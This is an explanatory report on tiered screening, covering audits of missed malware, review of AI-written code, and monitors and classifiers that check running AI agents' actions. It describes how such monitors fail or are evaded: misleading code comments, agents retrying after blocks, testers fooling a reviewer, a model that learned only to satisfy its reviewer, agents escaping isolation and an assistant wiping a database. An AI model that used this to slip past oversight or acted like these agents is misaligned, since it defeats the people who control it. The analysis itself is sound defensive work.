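Mohl and colleagues used this kind of calculation to plan their reviews. To rule out a flaw in more than 5% of records, they needed about 75 clean reviews from people, assuming people spot 80% of flaws, or 120 from a scanner that spots 50%. If the readers of the 140 skills would have recognised 80% of threats, the bound rises from 126 misses to about 158. The true value of *s* is hard to know, but inserting known malware into the audit would provide an estimate, at least for familiar types.

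Auditing a larger sample doesn't reveal malware that the audit method can't detect. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. None of the skills' files mentions the script, so the agent never ran it in the sandbox. An audit that relied on sandbox runs could examine thousands of such skills without detecting any of them.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a trial that took biopsies from men whose blood test result was below a common threshold for further investigation. The biopsies found prostate cancer in 17% of these men. The true share was probably higher, because biopsies also miss tumours. In a study of cadavers, 12-sample biopsies detected 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, but 80% of the clinically significant ones.

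An audit of what the first tier let through should use a method whose errors differ from the first tier's. *SkillScreen* (2026) trained a detector for malicious skills five times, with different random starting points. All five versions missed the same 42 malicious skills, so a defender who audited one version with another would have missed them too. GPT-5.5, a different model, recognised nine of them.

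Human reviewers can't always settle whether a skill is malicious either. Of the 359 flagged skills in the scan by Etteib and colleagues, 121 remained in dispute after independent review. The scan's precision of 83% seems to count only the 131 malicious skills and 27 false alarms, leaving out the disputed cases and the offensive security tools. An audit should report disputed cases separately, because counting them all as benign could make it seem that the first tier let nothing malicious through.

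### Waiting for better labels

Some misses are discovered later, when antivirus companies write new signatures or investigators uncover a campaign. A defender who keeps every cleared sample, or at least its hash and score, can search the archive for matches. Each match is a confirmed miss, found without random review. Wang and colleagues reported 262 undisclosed malicious skills, which would give the registries that hosted them many such leads.

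Later discoveries of malware can also be used to estimate recall, but only if they didn't depend on the first tier's decisions. Reports from infected customers don't work, because they come almost entirely from malware that got through. A list of malicious files from another company is better. Suppose 40 files on the list also appeared in the defender's stream, and the first tier escalated 34 of them. Its estimated recall is 85%, with a plausible range of about 71% to 93%. The estimate covers only malware that somebody eventually noticed, so it may be too high for malware designed to stay hidden.

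Cleared samples often enter later datasets as "benign", even if nobody has examined them. Raff and Nicholas warn that labels based on antivirus verdicts favour what those products already recognise. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a paper on detecting malware in copies of computer memory, found no independent check of the benign labels in any of the datasets it used. It proposes recording whether each item is clean, compromised, disputed or unverified, along with the method, the reviewer and the date. With such records, a defender could leave unverified samples out of recall calculations and recheck old verdicts when a better method becomes available.

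## Should code written by an untrusted AI be read, run or both?

Malware that gets past one company's first tier is often detected later, when another company writes a signature for it. But when an AI coding agent changes a company's private code, nobody outside the company sees the change, so the company has to judge it before merging it into the main copy of the code.

The change usually arrives as a diff, a list of the lines the agent added and removed. A reviewer can read the diff alone, read it alongside the repository (all the code it belongs to), run the changed program in a sandbox, or combine these. The reviewer is often another AI model, because people can't keep up. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

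### How does this differ from malware?

Malware analysts want to know whether a program is hostile, while code reviewers want to know whether a change is correct. The same line of code can be an honest mistake or a planted flaw. A sandbox that monitors for stolen passwords or disabled security features will not flag a function that returns the wrong date.

The code also has to be useful, or nobody will accept it. This helps the reviewer, who can test the change against a description of what it should do. But it also makes false alarms more harmful, because each one delays or discards work that somebody wanted.

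The AI that wrote the code may also have information about how it will be reviewed. It can read a repository's tests and review instructions, and it writes many of the comments that the reviewer will read. In OpenAI's coding system Codex, the same underlying model writes the code and automatically reviews it, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The errors made in writing and reviewing may therefore overlap more than those of a scanner and a sandbox. The team watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but has no clean way to measure this.

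### A function that fails on one date in 1,461

Suppose a subscription service asks an agent for a function that returns the renewal date one year after a purchase. The agent's function adds one to the year and keeps the month and day. This works on 1,460 of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle, but a purchase on 29 February produces a date that doesn't exist, and the program stops with an error.

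A reviewer who thinks of leap years can see the error in the diff. Reading the rest of the repository might show that another function already moves 29 February purchases to 28 February, in which case there is no flaw. Running the function on 100 random dates has only a 7% chance of revealing the error, and raising that to 95% would take about 4,400 dates.

Here a tester can try all 1,461 dates in less than a second. But if the result also depended on 400 time zones and 150 currencies, the tester would face more than 87 million combinations. And if the function returned 1 March instead of stopping, the tester would have to know whether the company wanted 28 February. The quickest check is to read the line, suspect leap days and run the function once on 29 February.

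| Check | Evidence | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the diff | Mistakes visible in the changed lines | One model call, or a person's time | Flaws that depend on other code |
| Read it with the repository | What the surrounding code does and expects | Many steps of searching and reading | Paths that the reader doesn't follow, and libraries whose code isn't there |
| Run tests in a sandbox | What the program did with particular inputs | A working test environment for each repository | Flaws that no test triggers |
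| Read, then run tests based on the reading | The result of testing a specific suspicion | Both of the above | Flaws that the reader doesn't suspect and no test triggers |

### Does the rest of the repository help a reader?

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how much a model can learn without running a repository's code. They gave it 200 changes written by an AI agent, half of them correct, and asked whether each would produce the same test results as a known correct solution. They compared its answers with real test runs.

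| What the model could use | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The two changes and a description of the problem | 80% | 86% |
| Also the full text of the changed files | 82% | 87.5% |
| The whole repository | 84.5% | 87% |
| The whole repository, with a written trace for every test | 91.5% | 93% |

Access to the repository made little difference to the stronger model. Requiring it to write down, step by step, what each test would do raised its accuracy by six percentage points but roughly doubled the number of steps it took.

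In one of their examples, an agent had changed how Django, a toolkit for building websites, prints the two-digit form of years before 1000. The new line called a function named "format", which a reader who saw only that line would take for Python's built-in function. But Django's date module has its own "format", which expects a date instead of a number, so the new code crashes. The model found this bug only when it had to trace the call.

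These figures overstate accuracy in ordinary review, where the reviewer doesn't have a correct solution to compare with. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight models the diffs from 350 real changes, and they found only 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Adding more context to the prompt made the results worse. *AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of wrong review comments. Context probably helps more when a reviewer can look up what it needs than when somebody pastes a lot of it into the prompt.

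Even a reviewer that can search the repository misses many problems. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* by Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), a recent OpenAI model reviewed 339 changes written by AI agents. Given the diff and the repository, it found 23% of the known problems. When it could also read the agent's work log, it found 26%, and better ways of presenting the log raised this to 27–30%. The same model had produced the list of known problems by comparing each change with a reference solution, so some of the problems it missed may be matters of taste.

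### What does running the code add?

The most direct comparison comes from Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They asked models to judge whether programs had security flaws, either from the source code or from a trace of what the program did when it ran. They also tried using fixed rules to classify the clear traces, leaving only the rest to a model.

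| Judge | Evidence | Recall | False-positive rate | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Source code | 72% | 50% | $1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Trace | 99.8% | 24% | $0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Source code | 73% | 37% | $0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Trace | 71% | 4% | $0.13 |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5.2 | Trace | 99.8% | 3% | $0.09 |

The costs that Le and colleagues report as per-example are probably totals for all 119 tasks, because GPT-5.2 used only about 1,600 tokens for each judgement of source code, which should cost around a cent.

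Traces reduced false alarms for both models but raised recall for only one. The test also overstated how well running the code would work in practice, because the benchmark supplied the inputs that expose the flaws. In the subscription example, this is like showing the judge a run on 29 February. The experiment measures how well a model interprets a run, not whether anyone would have thought of the right input.

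*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that had to find the flaw themselves. AI agents planted 1,088 memory errors in changes to 14 open-source libraries. Three reviewers, all able to search the code and run it, caught and repaired 85%, 88% and 91% of them. On one type of change, Claude Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the flaws when it ran no code and 94% when it did. This difference doesn't show that running code helped, because a reviewer that already suspects a flaw is more likely to run a test.

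Running the project's existing tests did not help. Reviewers ran them more often in reviews that missed the flaw than in reviews that caught it. Claude Sonnet 5 once approved a flawed change after it had passed 22 tests and about 800,000 automatically generated inputs, but Sonnet had never opened the altered parts of the project's history. Writing a new test for the change was a much better sign that a reviewer would catch the flaw. Sonnet wrote no new test in 60% of the reviews where it missed the flaw and 27% of those where it caught it.

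Some of the misses would not matter in a tiered system. GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model, missed 100 flaws, but in 79 of those cases it rejected the change and then repaired the wrong code. A first tier only has to escalate a change, so with those 79 rejections counted as successes, only about 2% of the flaws would have passed the first tier. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers reject sound changes, so we don't know how many false alarms this rule would cause.

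### Flaws that the tests don't catch

Planted memory errors are easier to recognise than many mistakes, because a crash proves that they exist. Shen and colleagues studied less clear-cut flaws in 90 changes to Django written by AI agents. All 90 passed the tests of a widely used benchmark, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. A first tier that relied on the benchmark's tests would have cleared all 55.

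Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the repository and run their own tests.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes caught | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
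| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes that pass the tests and 167 of them are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues estimate for Django. A review by Opus at medium effort would cost $95. It would catch 88 of the wrong changes, miss 79 and reject about 48 correct ones. Of the changes it accepts, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% without a review.

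The true recall may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the strict test may require something that wasn't in the original request, so accepting the change may have been reasonable. The sample is small and comes from one project, and two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which sells a tool that reviews code in this way.

At these prices, a company can afford to have a model review every change. The people who check what the model rejects are scarcer, and they are still needed because none of the tested models was accurate enough to work without them.

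### Should a reviewer report every suspicion?

OpenAI decided against it. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 the repository and the ability to run code made it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms than it did with the diff alone. They then accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each reported finding to have a high value:

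value = *P*(correct) × loss avoided − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being correct. A correct finding saves an hour of later repairs, a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of damage, and checking takes five minutes either way. The expected value is 30 − 5 − 5, or 20 minutes, so the reviewer should report it. At a 15% chance, the expected value is −4.5 minutes, so the reviewer should not report it.

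But if the flaw could expose a payroll system and take up 1,000 hours, even a 1% chance makes the finding worth almost ten hours. Under the same formula, the reviewer should therefore make few comments on ordinary bugs and many on possible sabotage. A company that distrusts the author should make the reviewer more sensitive than OpenAI's default, at least for important code.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures suggest many comments are useful, but they don't measure what the reviewer missed. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computing time in tests on known issues, recall fell faster for code written by a model than for code written by people.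 Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Can a reviewer be talked out of a finding?

The main argument against relying on reading is that the AI that wrote the code also wrote the explanation of it. *ALIBI* (2026) reports that misleading comments in the code made four AI vulnerability detectors miss flaws in more than 90% of attempts. Comments cannot change what a program does when it runs. If the renewal function fails on 29 February, the trace will be the same whether or not a comment says the function handles leap years.

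Le and colleagues found a related problem in a model that had no intent to deceive. The model revised its code for five rounds, using feedback from either a second model that read the source code or a system that ran attacks against the program. With feedback from the reader, the share of programs the reader rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but independent tests showed no improvement. A model that keeps revising until a reader is satisfied may learn only what satisfies the reader. With feedback from the attacks, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 61% to 87%.

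Traces can mislead too. A badly written test may carry out the forbidden action itself, or replace the function it is supposed to test. In one set of experiments, Le and colleagues' checks for such problems rejected 11% of the test scripts their models wrote. A program can also print whatever its author likes, so the evidence has to come from a recorder the program can't control.

Tests that the code's author ran are weak evidence, even when the author is honest. Lin, Zhu and colleagues studied agents that repair bugs in *To Run or Not to Run* (2026). For the two commercial agents, 81% to 100% of the failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks.

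The case for reading the code first is that a run tests only what somebody thought to test. SkillSentry's recall collapsed without the findings from its initial reading, and an unguided run can just as easily miss a leap-year error. A reader can also notice code that won't execute until a later date.

An author's claims can even be useful if the reviewer tests them. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent added a feature to a Python library that converts data from one form to another. The agent wrote in its log that the new feature would still apply users' custom conversion rules. The reviewer set up a rule that always returned 999, ran the new feature and got 1. The reviewer knew what to check from reading the log, and needed only one short run to show that the claim was false.

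An AI that reads code is better used to choose tests and escalate changes than to clear changes, especially when the code is important. A passing test shouldn't be enough to clear a change either, unless the test covers the behaviour that matters.

### Which changes are worth running?

To run code, someone has to maintain an environment with the right software versions for every repository, and a full set of tests can take hours. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) makes the general point that checks which don't run code are easier to operate, but can be less reliable and respond to style instead of correctness.

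When Lin and colleagues stopped Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from running a project's code, it used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Across the two commercial agents they tested, the share of bugs repaired fell by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Those agents were repairing bugs, and a reviewer who distrusts the code's author may gain more from running it. Still, the result suggests that running everything by default wastes effort.

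*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered approach that Meta has used. A model trained on past code changes flags the riskiest new ones. Overnight, a second system writes tests for them and looks for any that pass on the old code and fail on the new. Such a test proves that the program's behaviour has changed, but the engineer may have intended the change. Automatic filters therefore remove likely false alarms, which reduced the work for human reviewers by about 70%.

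In about six weeks, the team asked engineers about 41 suspicious results. Eight were real bugs, a precision of 20%, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, so the low precision was tolerable. The study doesn't report how many serious bugs were in changes that the first tier classified as safe.

### What if the sandbox fails?

Running untrusted code gives it a chance to do harm, so a careful reviewer runs it in a fresh environment with no real passwords and almost no network access. Shen and colleagues' reviewers, for example, could reach only the service that hosted the model.

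In everyday work, people often weaken such limits. OpenAI reports that its restrictions on Codex frustrate users because even simple scripts have to wait for approval. Some users switch the restrictions off, and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program might do. Isolation can also fail in a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as the research organisation METR reported the following month.

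This risk is a reason to read a change before running it, since a change that a reviewer rejects never has to run. It is a much weaker reason to merge a change without a sandbox run, because merged code will run anyway, on machines that hold real data and passwords.

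## Does tiered screening work for the actions of running AI agents?

Every check on a running agent's actions delays the user waiting for the result, whereas a reviewer can hold a code change for a day before merging it.

For a running agent, the sample is a single proposed action, such as a shell command, an email or a payment. The first tier is a fixed rule or a quick call to a model. The second is a stronger or slower model, a trial run in isolation (for example, on a copy of a database), or a person's decision.

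Some agent actions can't be undone. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's live database during what should have been routine work. Microsoft Defender detected Bad Rabbit 14 minutes late and could still protect the tenth user, but an alarm after a deletion doesn't restore the data.

The possible loss therefore matters at least as much as how suspicious an action looks. Suppose a model's judgement costs $0.0003, a person's costs $1, and either would stop 90% of harmful actions. If a bad edit takes $1 of work to undo, then under the cost rule for thresholds, asking the model is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.03%, and asking the person is never worthwhile. If the action could destroy a database worth $100,000, asking the person is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above one in 90,000.

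### Harm spread over many steps

A malware scanner receives the whole program at once, but a monitor watching an agent receives only what has happened so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a user asks an agent for information about a company's employee login page. The user next asks for an email written as if from the IT department, then for a new email account, and then asks the agent to send the email to employees. The agent collects the passwords that come back, logs in and sends the stolen data to the attacker.

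Creating an email account is usually harmless, but in this session it is part of a phishing attack, and a monitor can recognise that only by connecting it with the earlier requests. A first tier that judges each action separately may clear every step until the agent sends the email.

### Cheap rules before a language-model judge

Felicia and colleagues tested a simple tiered design on simulated coding agents. The first tier compares each step with 847 text patterns linked to attacks and calculates a confidence score. It clears steps that score 0.40 or below, flags those that score 0.80 or above, and sends the rest to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

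The rules settled 74.2% of the steps. The team also varied the share of runs in which the agent went rogue, meaning it did something harmful outside its task. As this share rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. At $0.0003 per judgement, having the model judge a million steps costs $300. Applying the rules first cuts this to $75.30 when 1% of runs go rogue and $80.70 when 20% do.

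The steady escalation rate makes costs predictable, but it also suggests that the rules choose poorly what to escalate. The figures fit a first tier that escalates about 25% of the steps in harmless runs and 34% of those in rogue runs. The first tier in this report's malware example escalates 2% of benign samples and 95% of malicious ones, so its escalation rate would rise from 2.9% to 20.6% over the same range.

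The savings don't measure recall, which the team tested on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, all from incident patterns not used to develop the rules. In the table, an alarm is timely if it comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps later.

| Screening | Cost per million steps | Rogue runs caught | Rogue runs with a timely alarm | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | $0 | 86.1% | 20% | 77.8% |
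| Rules, then the model | $77 | 75.9% | 30% | 44.4% |
| Model on every step | $300 | 95.4% | 85% | 5.6% |

The runs averaged about 13 steps, so a million steps make up roughly 79,000 runs. If 1% of these runs are rogue, putting the rules first saves about $225, but it also misses about 150 more rogue runs and wrongly flags about 30,000 more clean ones. Dismissing the extra false alarms would take a person 500 hours, even at one minute each.

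The combination does so badly because the rules can clear or flag a step without the model reviewing it. The model therefore can't catch the rogue steps that the rules clear or correct the rules' false alarms. Errors also accumulate over a run, since one wrong flag is enough to stop it. If errors were independent, wrongly flagging 4.5% of steps would stop 44% of clean 13-step runs.

The rules' recall of 86.1% is also misleading. On average, their first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong, and recall counts such an alarm as a success. Their alarms were no better timed than alarms at random steps. The definition of a timely alarm is also generous, because it includes an alarm three steps after a deletion, which is too late.

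These results depend heavily on the test set. On a larger set that shared incident patterns with the data used to develop the rules, the rules wrongly flagged 18.6% of clean runs and the model 36.4%, reversing the order. Another limitation is that language models wrote all the runs. The study is good evidence against letting these particular rules make final decisions, but it didn't test a version in which the rules could only clear runs or escalate them.

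### What does looking further back cost?

A monitor that has to recognise a phishing campaign needs to read earlier messages, and rereading them at every check is expensive. Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one conversation:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written

The tokens read and written are totals over all checks. The number of samples is how many times the model scores each check before the monitor averages the scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning can make each answer 10 to 100 times as long.

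The amount of text the monitor reads depends on how often it checks and how much of the conversation each check covers. The table shows both effects for an invented conversation with 200 tokens per message.

| Text read at each check | Frequency of checks | Tokens read, 60 messages | Tokens read, 120 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest message | Every message | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Newest message and the five before it | Every message | 69,000 | 141,000 |
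| Whole conversation so far | Every second message | 186,000 | 732,000 |
| Whole conversation so far | Every message | 366,000 | 1,452,000 |

Checking half as often roughly halves the computation needed for reading. Doubling the length of the conversation doubles that computation for a monitor that reads only the newest message, but quadruples it for one that rereads everything. A developer can reduce the difference by storing text the model has already processed. Less frequent checks also increase the risk that an irreversible action runs between two of them, which the formula leaves out.

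Reading the full history isn't always best for detection either. In one of Felicia and colleagues' experiments, when the model could read the five preceding steps, its first alarm was timely in 59% of the rogue runs it detected, compared with 55% when it could read the full history.

### Detection at a fixed rate of false alarms

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations. In some, the user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result such as an email contained a prompt injection.

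They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. They also recorded whether the first alarm came within the harm window, which starts when the agent commits to its first harmful step and ends with the action that carries out the overall goal. The table shows four monitors based on Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up goals: caught | Split-up goals: first alarm in window | Injections: caught | Injections: first alarm in window |
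|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks' intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 16 percentage points more of the split-up goals than one that read a single message at a time. A tiered monitor could read single messages first and the full conversation only after an escalation, but at this false-alarm rate it could catch at most 78% of the split-up goals.

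The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks failed on prompt injections because the harmless conversations contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had ignored them. The monitor reacted to the instructions whether or not the agent followed them, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. Judging the agent's action instead avoided most of this problem.

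On split-up goals, most alarms outside the window came early. Of the 21 early alarms the team examined, 18 were about preparation, such as drafting the phishing email. A company might want those alarms, so the low window figures partly reflect a strict definition of the window. However, the team chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance, the share of first alarms in the window fell from 43% to 21% for the monitor that judged the latest action, and from 50% to 38% for the one that used quotes.

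A smaller model would be cheaper to run as a first tier, but how well it works depends on the threat. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the smallest caught 78% of split-up goals when judging the latest action, and the largest caught 95%. The smallest caught only 46% of injections, compared with 99.8% for the largest, so a test on split-up goals alone would make the small model look much safer than it is.

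Even the better monitors are hard to use for final decisions. When the team reduced the allowed false-positive rate to 2%, five of the six main Gemma-based combinations of monitor and threat had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations got the highest possible score. A 10% rate is acceptable for a first tier, but nearly all the alarms would be false if harmful conversations were rare. Gemma also wrote the simulated conversations, and the attackers didn't adapt to the monitors, so recall in real use could be lower.

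### Two stages in Claude Code

Anthropic has published error rates for a tiered system that its customers use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the system, an alternative to asking the user to approve each action. Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse with version control. These rules depend on what an action could damage, whereas the patterns in StepShield depend on how the action looks.

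Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model is instructed to block when in doubt, and it first gives a one-word answer. If that answer is to block, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

| Test actions | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
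| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless actions, about 850 reach the second stage and 40 stay blocked, so the second stage removes 95% of the false alarms. But it also releases about 11% of the real dangerous actions it receives and 4% of the synthetic ones. In both tests, the second stage causes more than half of the misses, and better reasoning there could prevent them.

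In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A version that received only the actions missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked some that users had clearly requested.

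The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions when tuning the first stage, which probably makes that stage's 6.6% figure too low.

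When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. But retries also give the agent more chances to carry out a harmful plan. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Similar attempts will often get the same verdict, so the real figure should be lower.

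### A sandbox as the first tier

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox as its first tier, the opposite order from a malware pipeline. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that limits what an action can affect rather than testing whether it is harmful. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review. If the agent asks to act outside it, a separate model decides whether to allow the action.

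In an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Asking a person to approve every action outside the sandbox would have meant 720 interruptions.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. These figures measure recall only for actions that reach the reviewer, which excludes actions inside the sandbox. An agent could still damage project files there or write a flaw that takes effect after someone merges the code, so the system's overall recall is unknown. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused.

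A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some evidence of how much the whole tiered system adds. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with unrestricted access and 5.8% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but those models resisted almost every attack without it too, so the test gives little evidence about Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

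### Would a person catch more?

Anthropic also compared its classifier with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already seen at least 50 requests refused about 5%, which is consistent with reviewer fatigue.

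The study also shows how much the classifier's errors overlap with the testers'. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Having the testers check everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

These people worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The result applies to people who approve a long series of mostly harmless requests. It doesn't show how well an engineer would judge one request to delete a live database, especially after a classifier had marked it as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
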